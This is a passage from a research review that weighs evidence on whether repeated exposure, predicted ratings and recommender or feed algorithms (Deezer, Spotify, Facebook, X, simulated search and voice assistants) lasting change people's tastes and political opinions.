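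Pooled results are more modest. *Interventions for increasing fruit and vegetable consumption in children aged five years and under* (Hodder, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) combined 19 trials, with 2,140 children in total, of feeding practices such as repeatedly offering a vegetable. These practices increased vegetable intake by about 0.50 SD at an average follow-up of about eight weeks. That effect is close to Bornstein's pooled estimate for mere exposure, but it amounts to only about 5 grams of vegetables, roughly a mouthful. Some of the trials also used other techniques, such as rewards, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

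Tasting a food involves more than mere exposure, unlike seeing a thumbnail or an advertisement, because the child gets new information and sometimes a reward. Swallowing the food teaches children that it is filling and does not make them ill, which is a much stronger version of the safety signal that Zajonc proposed. Young children are also often wary of new foods, so they have more wariness to lose than adults looking at unfamiliar shapes.

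However, learning does not seem to explain the whole change. A baby learns what spinach tastes like within the first serving or two. If she rejects it in the first week and enjoys it in the third, her reaction to a familiar taste has changed, which is closer to a change in preference.

Parents also control what else a baby can eat, whereas a listener can skip a track. Families who find that a child has accepted a vegetable will probably keep serving it. The nine-month result may therefore partly reflect continued exposure, so it does not prove that a taste lasts without it.

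The babies' results also differ from Mrkva and Van Boven's finding that repetition did not increase liking for items with negative meanings. A bitter purée may be easier to get used to than a word such as "pain" because babies dislike the purée partly for being unfamiliar. If so, repetition could lead a listener to like a strange-sounding genre but not a singer whose opinions she detests.

### What listening records show

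Music services record far more repetition than a laboratory can. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) used records from Deezer, a French streaming service, to follow 124 tracks from seven albums released on the same day in November 2021. They selected the 125,000 users who had come across at least one of these tracks 40 times within two months. They counted a play of at least 30 seconds as a listen and anything shorter as a skip.

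The chance of a listen rose over the first several encounters and then gradually fell. To find the peak, Sguerra and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance at encounter *x* is Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048*x* − 0.0002*x*²), where Φ is the same bell-curve function as before. The chance is highest when *x* = 0.0048/(2 × 0.0002) = 12.

| Encounter with the track | Chance of listening, from the fitted curve |
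|---|---|
| 2nd | 78.9% |
| 12th | 79.5% |
| 40th | 74.8% |

On the curve, interest rises by only about half a percentage point before falling by nearly five. Sguerra and colleagues say the data were less symmetrical than the curve, so the real rise may have been larger. These users were also mostly fans who listened nearly 80% of the time from the start, which left little room for growth. For classic rock albums, which most users probably already knew, the chance of listening fell without rising first.

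These records add to mixed evidence on music. In Montoya and colleagues' pooled laboratory data, liking for sounds fell before it rose, the reverse of an upside-down U. Sguerra and colleagues also cite a review by Chmiel and Schubert in which 50 of 57 music studies fitted an upside-down U or a segment of one. That test is lenient, because liking that only rises or only falls can count as a segment.

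The rise in the Deezer data may also come from how the researchers chose the users. Someone who grows to like a track is more likely to reach 40 encounters with it than someone who loses interest. Selecting people who reached 40 therefore favours listeners whose interest grew, whether from repetition or from something else, such as a friend's enthusiasm or a concert.

A later Deezer study, *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks, without requiring 40 encounters. Users' tendency to listen again instead of skipping peaked after about ten plays, close to the earlier estimate. But fewer users remained at each higher play count, so results at different play counts describe different groups of people.

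For example, suppose 50 fans always have a 90% chance of finishing a track, 50 casual listeners always have a 50% chance, and anyone who skips it never returns. On the first play, 45 fans and 25 casual listeners finish, or 70% of the total. About 76% of those 70 finish the second play, and about 81% of those who remain finish the third. The completion rate rises steeply although nobody's taste has changed. Deezer users can come back after a skip, which weakens this selection but does not remove it.

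Sguerra and colleagues argue that recommenders should not treat every additional play as stronger evidence of liking. A listener who has played a song only a few times may still be getting to know it, and one who has played it many times may have since grown bored of it. They tried giving more weight to plays that followed common listening patterns. This slightly raised the share of held-out tracks that appeared among the top ten recommendations, from 2.39% to 2.47%.

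Listeners also replay music without an algorithm prompting them. In *Beyond the past*, Tran, Sguerra and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 900 million plays by Deezer users, including only tracks that users had selected themselves. In the sessions their model tried to predict, users had already played about 84% of the tracks. The data covered only the 50,000 most popular tracks, so the figure may not hold for obscure music. Still, a large share of the repeated listening in an app's records may reflect tastes that people already have. These records also miss listening elsewhere, so a track that looks new in a user's streaming history may be one she already knows from the radio, as *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) points out.

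Sudden changes in an artist's popularity offer a better comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Before They Were Cool*, studied the listening histories of 594,415 users of Last.fm, a site that records and displays what people play. They found 78 occasions between 2005 and 2013 when the number of people discovering an artist tripled in a month without a new release, for example because a song appeared in a film. They compared each artist's existing fans with fans of similar artists who had no such surge.

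Among fans who had drifted away, 29.6% returned within six months, compared with 25.0% in the comparison group. Those who were still listening also played more of the song that had attracted the newcomers, and its share of their plays rose by 3.0 percentage points from 8.4%. The two groups had not differed in how often fans stopped or returned during the six months before the surge, which makes it more likely that the surge caused the change.

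Chen and colleagues think the surge reminded people of an artist they already liked. This would be a change in attention rather than taste, and it fits their finding that the gains came mostly from light listeners and recent fans. Data aggregated by artist would have been misleading, because average plays per listener fell by 9% relative to comparison artists even though existing fans had become less likely to leave. The average fell because the surge had changed who was in the audience.

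### Six weeks with a new genre

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, tried to change listening directly. They asked Spotify users to choose a genre they were curious about and explore it for six weeks. The screen listed the genres furthest from each person's tastes first. Excluding inattentive participants, 338 people completed at least two of the four sessions, and 251 of them completed all four.

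The researchers randomly gave participants a starting playlist of either mostly typical tracks from the chosen genre or mostly tracks from that genre that resembled what they already played. In later sessions, participants used a slider to choose their own mix. Those who had started with typical tracks set the slider closer to the typical end a week later, but this difference then faded. Participants also became less enthusiastic about the playlists. About 86% said they had listened to the first one more than once, compared with 55% for the third.

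Liang and Willemsen looked for a change in taste by comparing participants' most-played Spotify tracks at the start and six weeks later. They described each track by its energy, cheerfulness, danceability and acoustic sound, and measured the average distance between a participant's top tracks and the chosen genre. The distance fell by 0.034 out of a possible 2. Their test result, from 251 people, implies a within-person *d* of about 0.34, so the shift was fairly consistent across participants, though tiny in musical terms.

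The study had no control group to show how much participants' listening would have changed without the tool. Many had chosen a genre far from their usual music, and someone whose recent listening happened to be unusually far from that genre would tend to move closer to it anyway. Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their tool caused the overall change.

The random assignment provides somewhat better evidence. People who started with typical tracks moved further towards the genre than those who started with personalised ones, and ordinary drift should have affected both groups equally. But the study playlists were in participants' own Spotify accounts, so playing them as instructed could have altered the list of most-played tracks. People who used Spotify less often showed larger shifts, which would be expected if the study's tracks made up more of their listening.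 The researchers took the final measurement at the start of the last session, so the results do not show whether anyone kept listening to the genre after the study.

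## Experiments on simulated search engines, feeds and recommenders

On a live service such as Spotify or Deezer, researchers can rarely separate the effect of one recommendation from everything else a person hears. Some researchers therefore build a copy of a platform and control every recommendation, post or answer that participants see. But the sessions are usually short, and the participants know they are in a study.

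### Predicted ratings

Some recommenders display a prediction of how much a user will like something, such as 4.2 stars out of 5. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether these predictions influence the ratings people give. People rated films they had already seen, and their ratings shifted towards the predictions shown.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* describes laboratory experiments in which people rated television programmes straight after watching them. Predicted ratings still influenced the ratings they gave, so the predictions seem to do more than fill in vague memories, such as those of a film seen a year ago.

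Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review this work, much of it their own, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. Raising or lowering the displayed rating prediction by one star moves people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appears for films, television programmes, songs and jokes, both when the researchers invent the predictions and when they alter real ones.

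In some of these experiments, researchers measured "rating drift", the gap between a person's rating and the system's real prediction. If the system predicts 3.2 stars but the screen shows 4.2 and the viewer gives 3.6, the drift is 0.4. This measure allows comparisons between people with different tastes.

Predicted ratings also affect what people will pay. In another set of experiments, participants listened to song samples and then named a price of up to 99 cents for each song. An extra star in the displayed prediction raised their offers by almost 20%. Since they were spending real money, they were probably not just copying the number to be agreeable.

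### Why a shifted rating is not yet a change of taste

Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring. In a classic experiment, people considered whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below an arbitrary number, then guessed the percentage. Those given 10% guessed lower than those given 65%.

When people see a predicted rating, part of the shift in their own ratings seems to arise as they turn a feeling into a number. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019) compared seven ways of displaying a prediction. None removed the bias, but it was smaller when the prediction appeared as a graphic and people answered in stars. If the prediction had changed only how much people enjoyed the programme, the format should have made little difference.

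The experiments on prices show that the effect does not require matching scales, because participants saw predicted ratings in stars and gave prices in cents. But a buyer who has heard only a sample could reasonably treat a high predicted rating as a hint that she will like the song more over time. She would then be paying more because of a belief that she might abandon after a few plays.

The shift also depends on people seeing a predicted rating. Adomavicius and colleagues report that showing people lists of top recommendations without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on how they rated the items. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect a music app that plays techno without showing a predicted rating to change a listener's ratings in this way.

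There is also little evidence about repetition. Showing users both a personal prediction and the average rating from other users shifted their ratings about as much as showing either alone. Adomavicius and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested whether the bias lasts even a day. Without evidence that it lasts, the shifted ratings do not meet the definition of a preference as a lasting disposition.

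### Being told that you will like a song

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), Cheung, Shih and colleagues presented predictions as sentences instead of numbers. Thirty people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 28. Each participant had rated 64 songs about three months earlier, and now heard ten-second excerpts from their 15 highest-rated and 15 lowest-rated songs. Before each excerpt, a message told them that they would like or dislike it. The messages came from three "recommendation systems", which were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time.

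A message predicting that people would dislike songs they had previously liked lowered their ratings of those songs by 0.78 points on a scale from 1 to 9. A message predicting that they would enjoy songs they had disliked raised ratings by 0.55 points. The larger shift is about a tenth of the scale, similar to the effect of one star in the earlier experiments.

People trusted the more accurate systems more, and their trust had adjusted within ten songs. But in the main analysis, the messages influenced ratings about equally whichever system they came from. Trust seemed to matter only when the researchers compared ratings song by song. In that comparison, messages predicting dislike lowered ratings by 0.26 points more when they came from the most accurate system than from the least accurate one (*p* = 0.02). Messages predicting enjoyment showed no such difference. The role of trust remains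 uncertain, because the study had 28 people and the effect appeared in one analysis but not the other.

Participants heard the same excerpts under all three systems, so the same song could come after a favourable message in one block and an unfavourable one in another. If a listener's rating of a song rises and falls with the latest message, her underlying taste has probably not changed. Cheung and colleagues collected each rating right after the excerpt and did not test listeners again later.

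### Three rounds of biased content

*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) reports the largest opinion shifts in this area. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California, has studied since 2013 how search engines and other platforms influence voters. His earlier experiments mostly showed people biased content once. The 2025 experiments, with 1,488 undecided American voters, tested whether further rounds of similarly biased content would shift opinions more.

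In all three experiments, participants read short biographies of two candidates, rated them and said how they would vote. They then used a simulated platform that favoured one candidate, the other or neither, and answered the same questions again. Most did this for three rounds, with the bias always in the same direction.

The first experiment, in May 2016, used a copy of Google and two real candidates, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Participants had up to 15 minutes per round to search 30 results. Everyone in a round could reach the same pages, but one group saw pages favourable to Trump at the top and another saw pages favourable to Clinton there. A separate set of participants searched only once.

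In the second experiment, Americans who knew almost nothing about Australian politics read simulated tweets about the 2019 contest between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Each round had 14 tweets, two of which were news alerts attacking one of the candidates. In the third, similar participants asked a simulated version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, about the same two men. They picked two questions from a list of five in each round, and for the two biased groups every answer helped the same candidate.

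The main measure was "vote manipulation power". If *p* people supported the favoured candidate before the biased content and *p′* supported him or her afterwards, then

vote manipulation power = 100 × (*p′* − *p*)/*p*

The measure is the increase in support as a percentage of initial support, so a gain of 10 people in 100 scores 20% if support starts at 50 and 100% if it starts at 10. A score of 98.6% therefore means that support nearly doubled, not that nearly everyone changed their mind.

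Epstein and colleagues report percentages and test statistics from which the number of people behind each score can be calculated. The table shows how many people supported the favoured candidate, with vote manipulation power in brackets.

| Simulated platform | People shown biased content for three rounds | Supporters at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
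| Search engine | 176 | 84 | 96 (14.3%) | 101 (20.2%) | 103 (22.6%) |
| Tweets | 322 | 165 | 247 (49.7%) | 267 (61.8%) | 279 (69.1%) |
| Voice assistant | 318 | 147 | 253 (72.1%) | 281 (91.2%) | 292 (98.6%) |

Support rose from 48% to 59% with the search engine, from 51% to 87% with the tweets and from 46% to 92% with the voice assistant. Participants also rated their voting preference on an 11-point scale from one candidate to the other. After three rounds, their ratings had shifted by 0.60 points with the search engine (about 0.2 SD of the starting ratings), 2.64 with the tweets (about 1.0 SD) and 3.18 with the voice assistant (about 1.2 SD).

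### How much the repetition added

The first round produced 63% of the final gain in supporters with the search engine, 72% with the tweets and 73% with the voice assistant. Epstein and colleagues call the effect of repeated exposure additive, but each further round added less than the one before. With the tweets, for example, the net gain was 82 supporters in the first round, 20 in the second and 12 in the third.

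With the voice assistant, this is partly because few people were left to persuade. That can't explain the results of the search experiment, because 80 of the 176 participants still did not support the favoured candidate after the first round. The candidate gained a net five supporters in the second round and only two more in the third.

Only the search experiment included people who saw biased content just once, which makes it the best test of repetition. The favoured candidate gained 11 supporters among the 176 people who searched once and 19 among the 176 who searched three times. Epstein and colleagues express these gains as percentages of the candidate's initial supporters (vote manipulation power) and report that the two scores, 11.5% and 22.6%, differ significantly (*p* = 0.006). But their test treats the scores as shares of all 176 people in each group. As shares of all participants,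 the gains are 6.3 and 10.8 percentage points, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* of about 0.19).

The results on the 11-point scale are even weaker evidence that repetition has an effect. The average rating moved by 0.62 points in the group that searched once and by 0.60 in the group that searched three times. Within the second group, the average shift grew from 0.40 after one search to 0.58 after two and 0.60 after three, a significant trend. So the evidence that extra rounds matter comes from following the same people over time, and it is much stronger for the tweets and the voice assistant.

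None of the experiments separates repetition from the amount of information. A participant had read two different attacks on a candidate after one round of tweets and six after three rounds. To isolate repetition, researchers would also need a group that read all six at once, or one that read the same two attacks three times.

The news alerts also attacked the candidate they repeatedly named. His average likeability fell by 3.67 points out of 10 over three rounds, while his opponent's rose by 0.05. Mere exposure predicts that people will warm to a name they keep seeing, but a fall is what one would expect from negative information about a stranger.

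### Weaknesses in the design, and the replies to them

Epstein and colleagues did not preregister the experiments. They also randomly cut the search sample from 801 usable participants to 528 to make all six groups the same size, although their tests did not require equal groups. Nothing suggests they picked a favourable draw, but a preregistered plan would have ruled that out.

Participants answered the same questions within minutes of seeing the content, up to four times in one sitting. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change. The control groups answered just as often and their answers barely changed, so repeated questioning alone doesn't push people towards one candidate. But the control groups saw balanced content, which gave them no hint about which candidate they might be expected to favour. Forcing people to choose between two names can also turn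 a slight preference into a full vote, as it did in the mock election in Rifaa.

The information was also one-sided. Apart from the short biographies, almost everything participants knew about Morrison and Shorten came from the experimenters. An Australian voter who read an alert attacking Shorten would have known his party and his record, and would probably have heard his reply.

Epstein and colleagues accept much of this. They say the shifts were especially large partly because participants didn't know the candidates, but that they chose a foreign election deliberately, to see how large the effect of biased content could be without other influences. Campaigns also spend heavily on undecided voters near election day, and many voters know surprisingly little. The researchers add that support also grew from round to round in the search experiment, where participants rated their familiarity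 with both candidates at about 8 out of 10.

Epstein and colleagues reject the objection that other sources would drown out a biased platform, arguing that opponents cannot counter an algorithm they don't control. They also argue that real users may see similarly biased content dozens or hundreds of times, so short experiments could understate the effect. This is possible, but the gains in all three experiments were shrinking by the third round. The researchers say they don't know whether further rounds would keep adding to the effect, and that their findings don't show how long it lasts.

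Repetition may also make manipulation easier to spot. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which used a simulated voice assistant, one biased answer produced a vote manipulation power of 43.8%, and 4.9% of participants suspected bias. With six biased answers, vote manipulation power rose to 65.8%, and the share of participants who suspected bias rose to 40.7%.

Suspicion depends on the format, however. In the new experiments, 26.4% of people who saw biased search results appeared to notice the bias, compared with 19.8% for the voice assistant and 2.2% for the tweets. These figures are probably too low, because someone could notice a bias without being bothered by it, and the researchers asked only whether anything had "bothered" participants, to avoid leading questions.

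### A slanted version of YouTube

Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a video site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. Their three preregistered experiments had 7,851 participants and covered gun control and the minimum wage. The 2025 version in the journal PNAS has four experiments and nearly 9,000 participants.

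Participants first took a survey of their opinions. A week later, they visited the site. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a starting video and a recommendation system. After each video, the site offered four more to choose from. The balanced system offered an equal mix of supporting and opposing views. The slanted system mainly offered videos from the same side as the one the participant had just watched, and it was more slanted than YouTube's own recommendations. Participants could skip videos, and after watching up to five they took a second survey.

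The slanted system changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but it had only minimal effects on their opinions about the policy. Liu and colleagues also did not find the predicted effects on trust in the media or hostility towards the other party's supporters. The null result is informative because it shows that a recommender can change what people watch for an evening without changing their political views.

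Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments do not address long-term exposure or unusually susceptible people. They also say that academic experiments cannot detect very small effects. A shift of 0.05 SD, for example, could matter across a whole electorate, but researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they also measured opinions beforehand, and first and second answers correlated at 0.8, they would still need about 2,300 per group.

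### Why the two sets of results differ

The most obvious difference is what participants already knew. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, whereas Epstein's participants had barely heard of Morrison or Shorten. Epstein's results fit this explanation. Biased content moved support by 11 percentage points when the candidates were Trump and Clinton, and by 35 to 46 points when participants barely knew the candidates. The platforms also differed, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

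The studies also made different comparisons. Epstein and colleagues pushed two groups in opposite directions and measured how far each moved towards its assigned candidate. Liu and colleagues compared a slanted menu with a balanced one, so the balanced group also saw some videos that favoured each side. A slanted system that follows a viewer's own choices will also tend to show her arguments she already accepts, which can do little to change her opinion.

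Participants on the video site had more control than those in the voice experiment. Even the slanted system sometimes offered videos from the other side, and people could skip what they did not want to watch. In each round of the voice experiment, people could choose their questions, but the answers favoured the same candidate whatever they asked.

Finally, the two teams asked for different kinds of answers. Participants choosing between two unfamiliar candidates had to form an opinion on the spot, whereas those rating their support for gun control reported an opinion they already held. The week between Liu's surveys also made it harder for participants to recall their first answers and deliberately adjust them.

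The two sets of results are therefore compatible. One-sided information can strongly influence users' first impressions of people or products they know nothing about, but slanted recommendations do little, at least in one session, to change views they have held for years. Most political content in a feed concerns familiar parties and issues, so Liu's experiments are the better guide to its usual effect. Epstein's may be a better guide to effects in a local election with little news coverage.

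### Two weeks of health articles

Both teams showed participants the biased content in a single sitting. The Romanian experiment on dietary supplements, described earlier, spread its articles over two weeks and measured attitudes at the start, after one week and at the end. Participants rated how effective and how harmful they thought supplements were, and how willing they would be to recommend them. Secară and Opre combined the three answers into a score out of 300. The table gives the group averages.

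| Articles read | Start | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 190 | 201 | 206 |
| Critical | 202 | 151 | 148 |
| About space (control group) | 204 | 188 | 188 |

Relative to the control group, the critical articles lowered attitudes by 36 points in the first week and another 2 in the second, while the favourable articles raised them by about 27 points in the first week and another 5 in the second. As in Epstein's experiments, later exposures added much less than early ones, even though every article was new.

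Secară and Opre attribute the changes to fluency, arguing that repetition made the claims easier to take in and so more believable. They doubt that the quality of the arguments caused the changes, because all the groups trusted their articles about equally. But equally trustworthy articles that argue for opposite conclusions should move readers in opposite directions, so the result is just as consistent with ordinary persuasion. Reading time did not explain how much people changed, though it is a crude measure of attention.

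Participants took the final survey right after the last article, so the experiment shows that the shift lasted while they were still receiving articles, but not whether it continued afterward. Of the 345 people who enrolled, 117 dropped out, which could bias the comparison if the reasons for leaving differed between groups.

### Two days with a news recommender

*More of the Same?*, by Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, tested something closer to an ordinary personalised feed. Participants said which of 12 news topics they liked, browsed a feed of up to 30 recent articles and saved at least five. When they returned 48 hours later, a recommender used the saved articles to build each of them a new feed. The share of the new feed that resembled their saved articles was 70% for one group and 30% for the other. Of the 200 people who started, 166 completed both sessions.

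Interest in the topics hardly changed. The average change for each topic was between −0.08 and +0.02, and none was significant. However, participants answered the second set of questions about topics before they saw the personalised feed. Their answers therefore cover only the two days after one ordinary browsing session and don't measure any effect of the recommender.

The analysis also pooled both groups. If half the participants had become keener on politics and the other half less keen, the average would have shown no change.

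People whose personalised feed resembled their earlier choices clicked on 5.5 articles on average, down from 5.9 in the first session, while the other group's clicks fell from 5.8 to 4.1. Kasangu and colleagues describe the difference between these declines as not significant, although its *p* value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the articles they chose, so a closer match may have kept people clicking without making them more satisfied.

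## Randomised experiments on live social media feeds

On a live platform, researchers can change the feed that people already use for weeks or months. During that time, participants still hear about the same subjects from friends, television and other websites. Most such experiments are about politics. Several compare an algorithmic feed, in which a recommender selects and ranks the posts, with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

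### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics ran a set of experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 40,000 volunteers took part, according to Inquirer's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*.

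People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But their opinions on issues, political knowledge and affective polarisation (how much warmer they felt towards their own party than towards the other one) did not change significantly.

A second experiment tested curated repetition more directly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the platform ranked all content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in some of these users' feeds. Such sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight preregistered outcomes,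 including affective polarisation, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome.

That result is precise, but a shift slightly below 0.12 SD would still move nearly 5 people in 100 across the median. The treatment was also weak, because Facebook users see little politics. For the median American user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. That is about 4 posts in 100, so cutting them by a third removes roughly 1 post in 100 from the feed.

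Both experiments also tested the effect of taking something away from people, many of whom had used the platforms for years. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content partly because increasing it would have raised ethical concerns. If a feed had already shaped someone's opinions, three months of a different feed might not undo that. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Marketplace that a two-year experiment, or one outside an election campaign, might have given a different answer.

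### Turning the algorithm on at X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithmic feed both on and off. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

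About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Random assignment therefore created four groups: 580 people turned the algorithm on, 626 stayed on the chronological feed, 1,841 turned the algorithm off and 1,918 kept it on. The table shows their answers at the end of the experiment.

| Answer in the final survey | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Kept algorithm on | Turned algorithm off |
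|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of priorities matching those of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on shifted opinions on these questions by about 5 to 7 percentage points in a conservative direction. The shift was 0.12 SD (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change.

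Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. If it had reversed the effect of turning the algorithm on, the index would have fallen by 0.12 SD. Instead, the index rose by 0.017 SD, and the reported *p* value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and off is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

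The third column of the table also suggests the effect may level off. After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. If its influence kept growing for years, the long-standing users' answers should have shifted much further. But participants had not been randomly assigned to their original feed, so other differences between the groups could be masking further growth.

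### How secure the result is

Only 580 people turned the algorithm on, and detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations normally takes about 1,100 people per group. Gauthier and colleagues partly made up for the small sample by adjusting for party, age, education, use of X and other characteristics, which removes much of the ordinary variation in political opinion. Their confidence interval is about as narrow as an unadjusted comparison with 1,100 people per group would give.

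The true effect could still be smaller than 0.12, because with this much precision only estimates above about 0.085 SD are significant.

About 85% of participants said they stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension record their setting, 89% were on the assigned feed. When people ignore their assignment, the measured effect usually shrinks, so this is unlikely to have produced the result. Participants who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7% compared with 20.9%), but the researchers found that this did not explain the effect either.

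Selection is a more serious problem when comparing the effect of turning the algorithm on with that of turning it off. People had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics. But they could not rule out a personality difference, such as a stronger wish for control, that also affects how people respond to an algorithm.

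The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the pattern is real, the feed strengthened views that people were already inclined towards. That would resemble the laboratory finding that repetition does little to make people like things they already dislike.

### Following accounts the algorithm introduced

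Gauthier and colleagues suggest an explanation for why turning the algorithm off had no effect. An algorithmic feed shows people accounts they do not follow. Some people then follow those accounts and continue to see them in a chronological feed, so the algorithm can still influence them after they turn it off.

To test this, the researchers collected lists of the accounts people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who turned the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. Turning it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

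They also used the browser extension to check what was in participants' chronological feeds at the end. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had turned the algorithm on than for people who had not (interval 2.6 to 15.5). People who had turned it on would therefore have kept seeing more conservative content than before if they had gone back to the chronological feed. This is the best evidence for the explanation, but only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most of them had probably started on the algorithmic feed.

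This explanation may also account for the null result at Meta, since people who moved to a chronological feed kept the same friends and pages. It fits less well with the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, who reduced posts from those sources and still found no effect. The amount of politics on each platform may explain the difference. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, so changing whom someone follows affects far more political content there than on Facebook.

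In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, researchers gave X users an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Compared with a control group, these users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5%, and the effect lasted for at least six months. This suggests that the accounts people follow help maintain political hostility. The lasting effect does not necessarily mean that the users themselves changed lastingly, because unfollowing the influencers continued to alter their feeds every day.

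### A change in preference or in the supply of information

The X results are more consistent with a change in the information users saw than with a change in their preferences. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the first 100 posts in the chronological feed and 17.1% in the algorithmic one. News organisations' share changed much more, falling from 26.7% to 11.3%, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

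People who turned on the algorithm saw two or three more conservative posts in every hundred and about fifteen fewer from news organisations. Reading different things about the investigations into Trump might have changed their views of them. The missing news reports could have mattered as much as the repeated conservative posts, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Policy priorities are closer to preferences, because they involve ranking one thing above another. But people also rank crime higher when they hear more about it, and that ranking may reverse when the news changes. Party identification and feelings towards the parties are more stable dispositions, and neither changed.

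The algorithm may have introduced people to accounts they would have liked all along, as MovieLens did with films, so choosing to follow those accounts doesn't necessarily show a new taste. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), likewise thought that the effects came from engagement and amplified content, not from direct ideological persuasion.

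People who turned the algorithm on were still using it when they gave their final survey answers, so nobody knows whether their opinions would have lasted without it. Researchers could find out by letting people use the algorithm for seven weeks, restoring their original feed and list of accounts, and asking the same questions a few months later. If the conservative shift remained, it would be good evidence that their dispositions had changed.

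### Reordering hostile posts

Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025). They built a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed and used a language model to score political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four.

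The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. For the first three days, the extension did not change their feeds. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by 23% in the second.

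On the day after the experiment, participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with control groups, seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.1 points (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 points (interval −4.79 to −0.17). About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have guessed what the researchers were testing.

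Both results are barely significant, but they come from separate groups and point in opposite directions, as predicted, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce both. The effect sizes are less certain and may be overestimates, because the interval for the first result implies only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points.

Part of the effect may have been temporary. Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4 in short surveys that participants answered inside the feed during the week. Neither effect was significant in the survey afterwards. The effect on feelings towards the other party remained the next day, but Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether it lasted longer.

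Other research on X has found similar momentary reactions. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked users how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. Users felt better about their own side and worse about the other after reading tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from the chronological feed. The researchers say it is unclear whether such reactions add up to a lasting change in attitudes.

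### Six months of altered feeds

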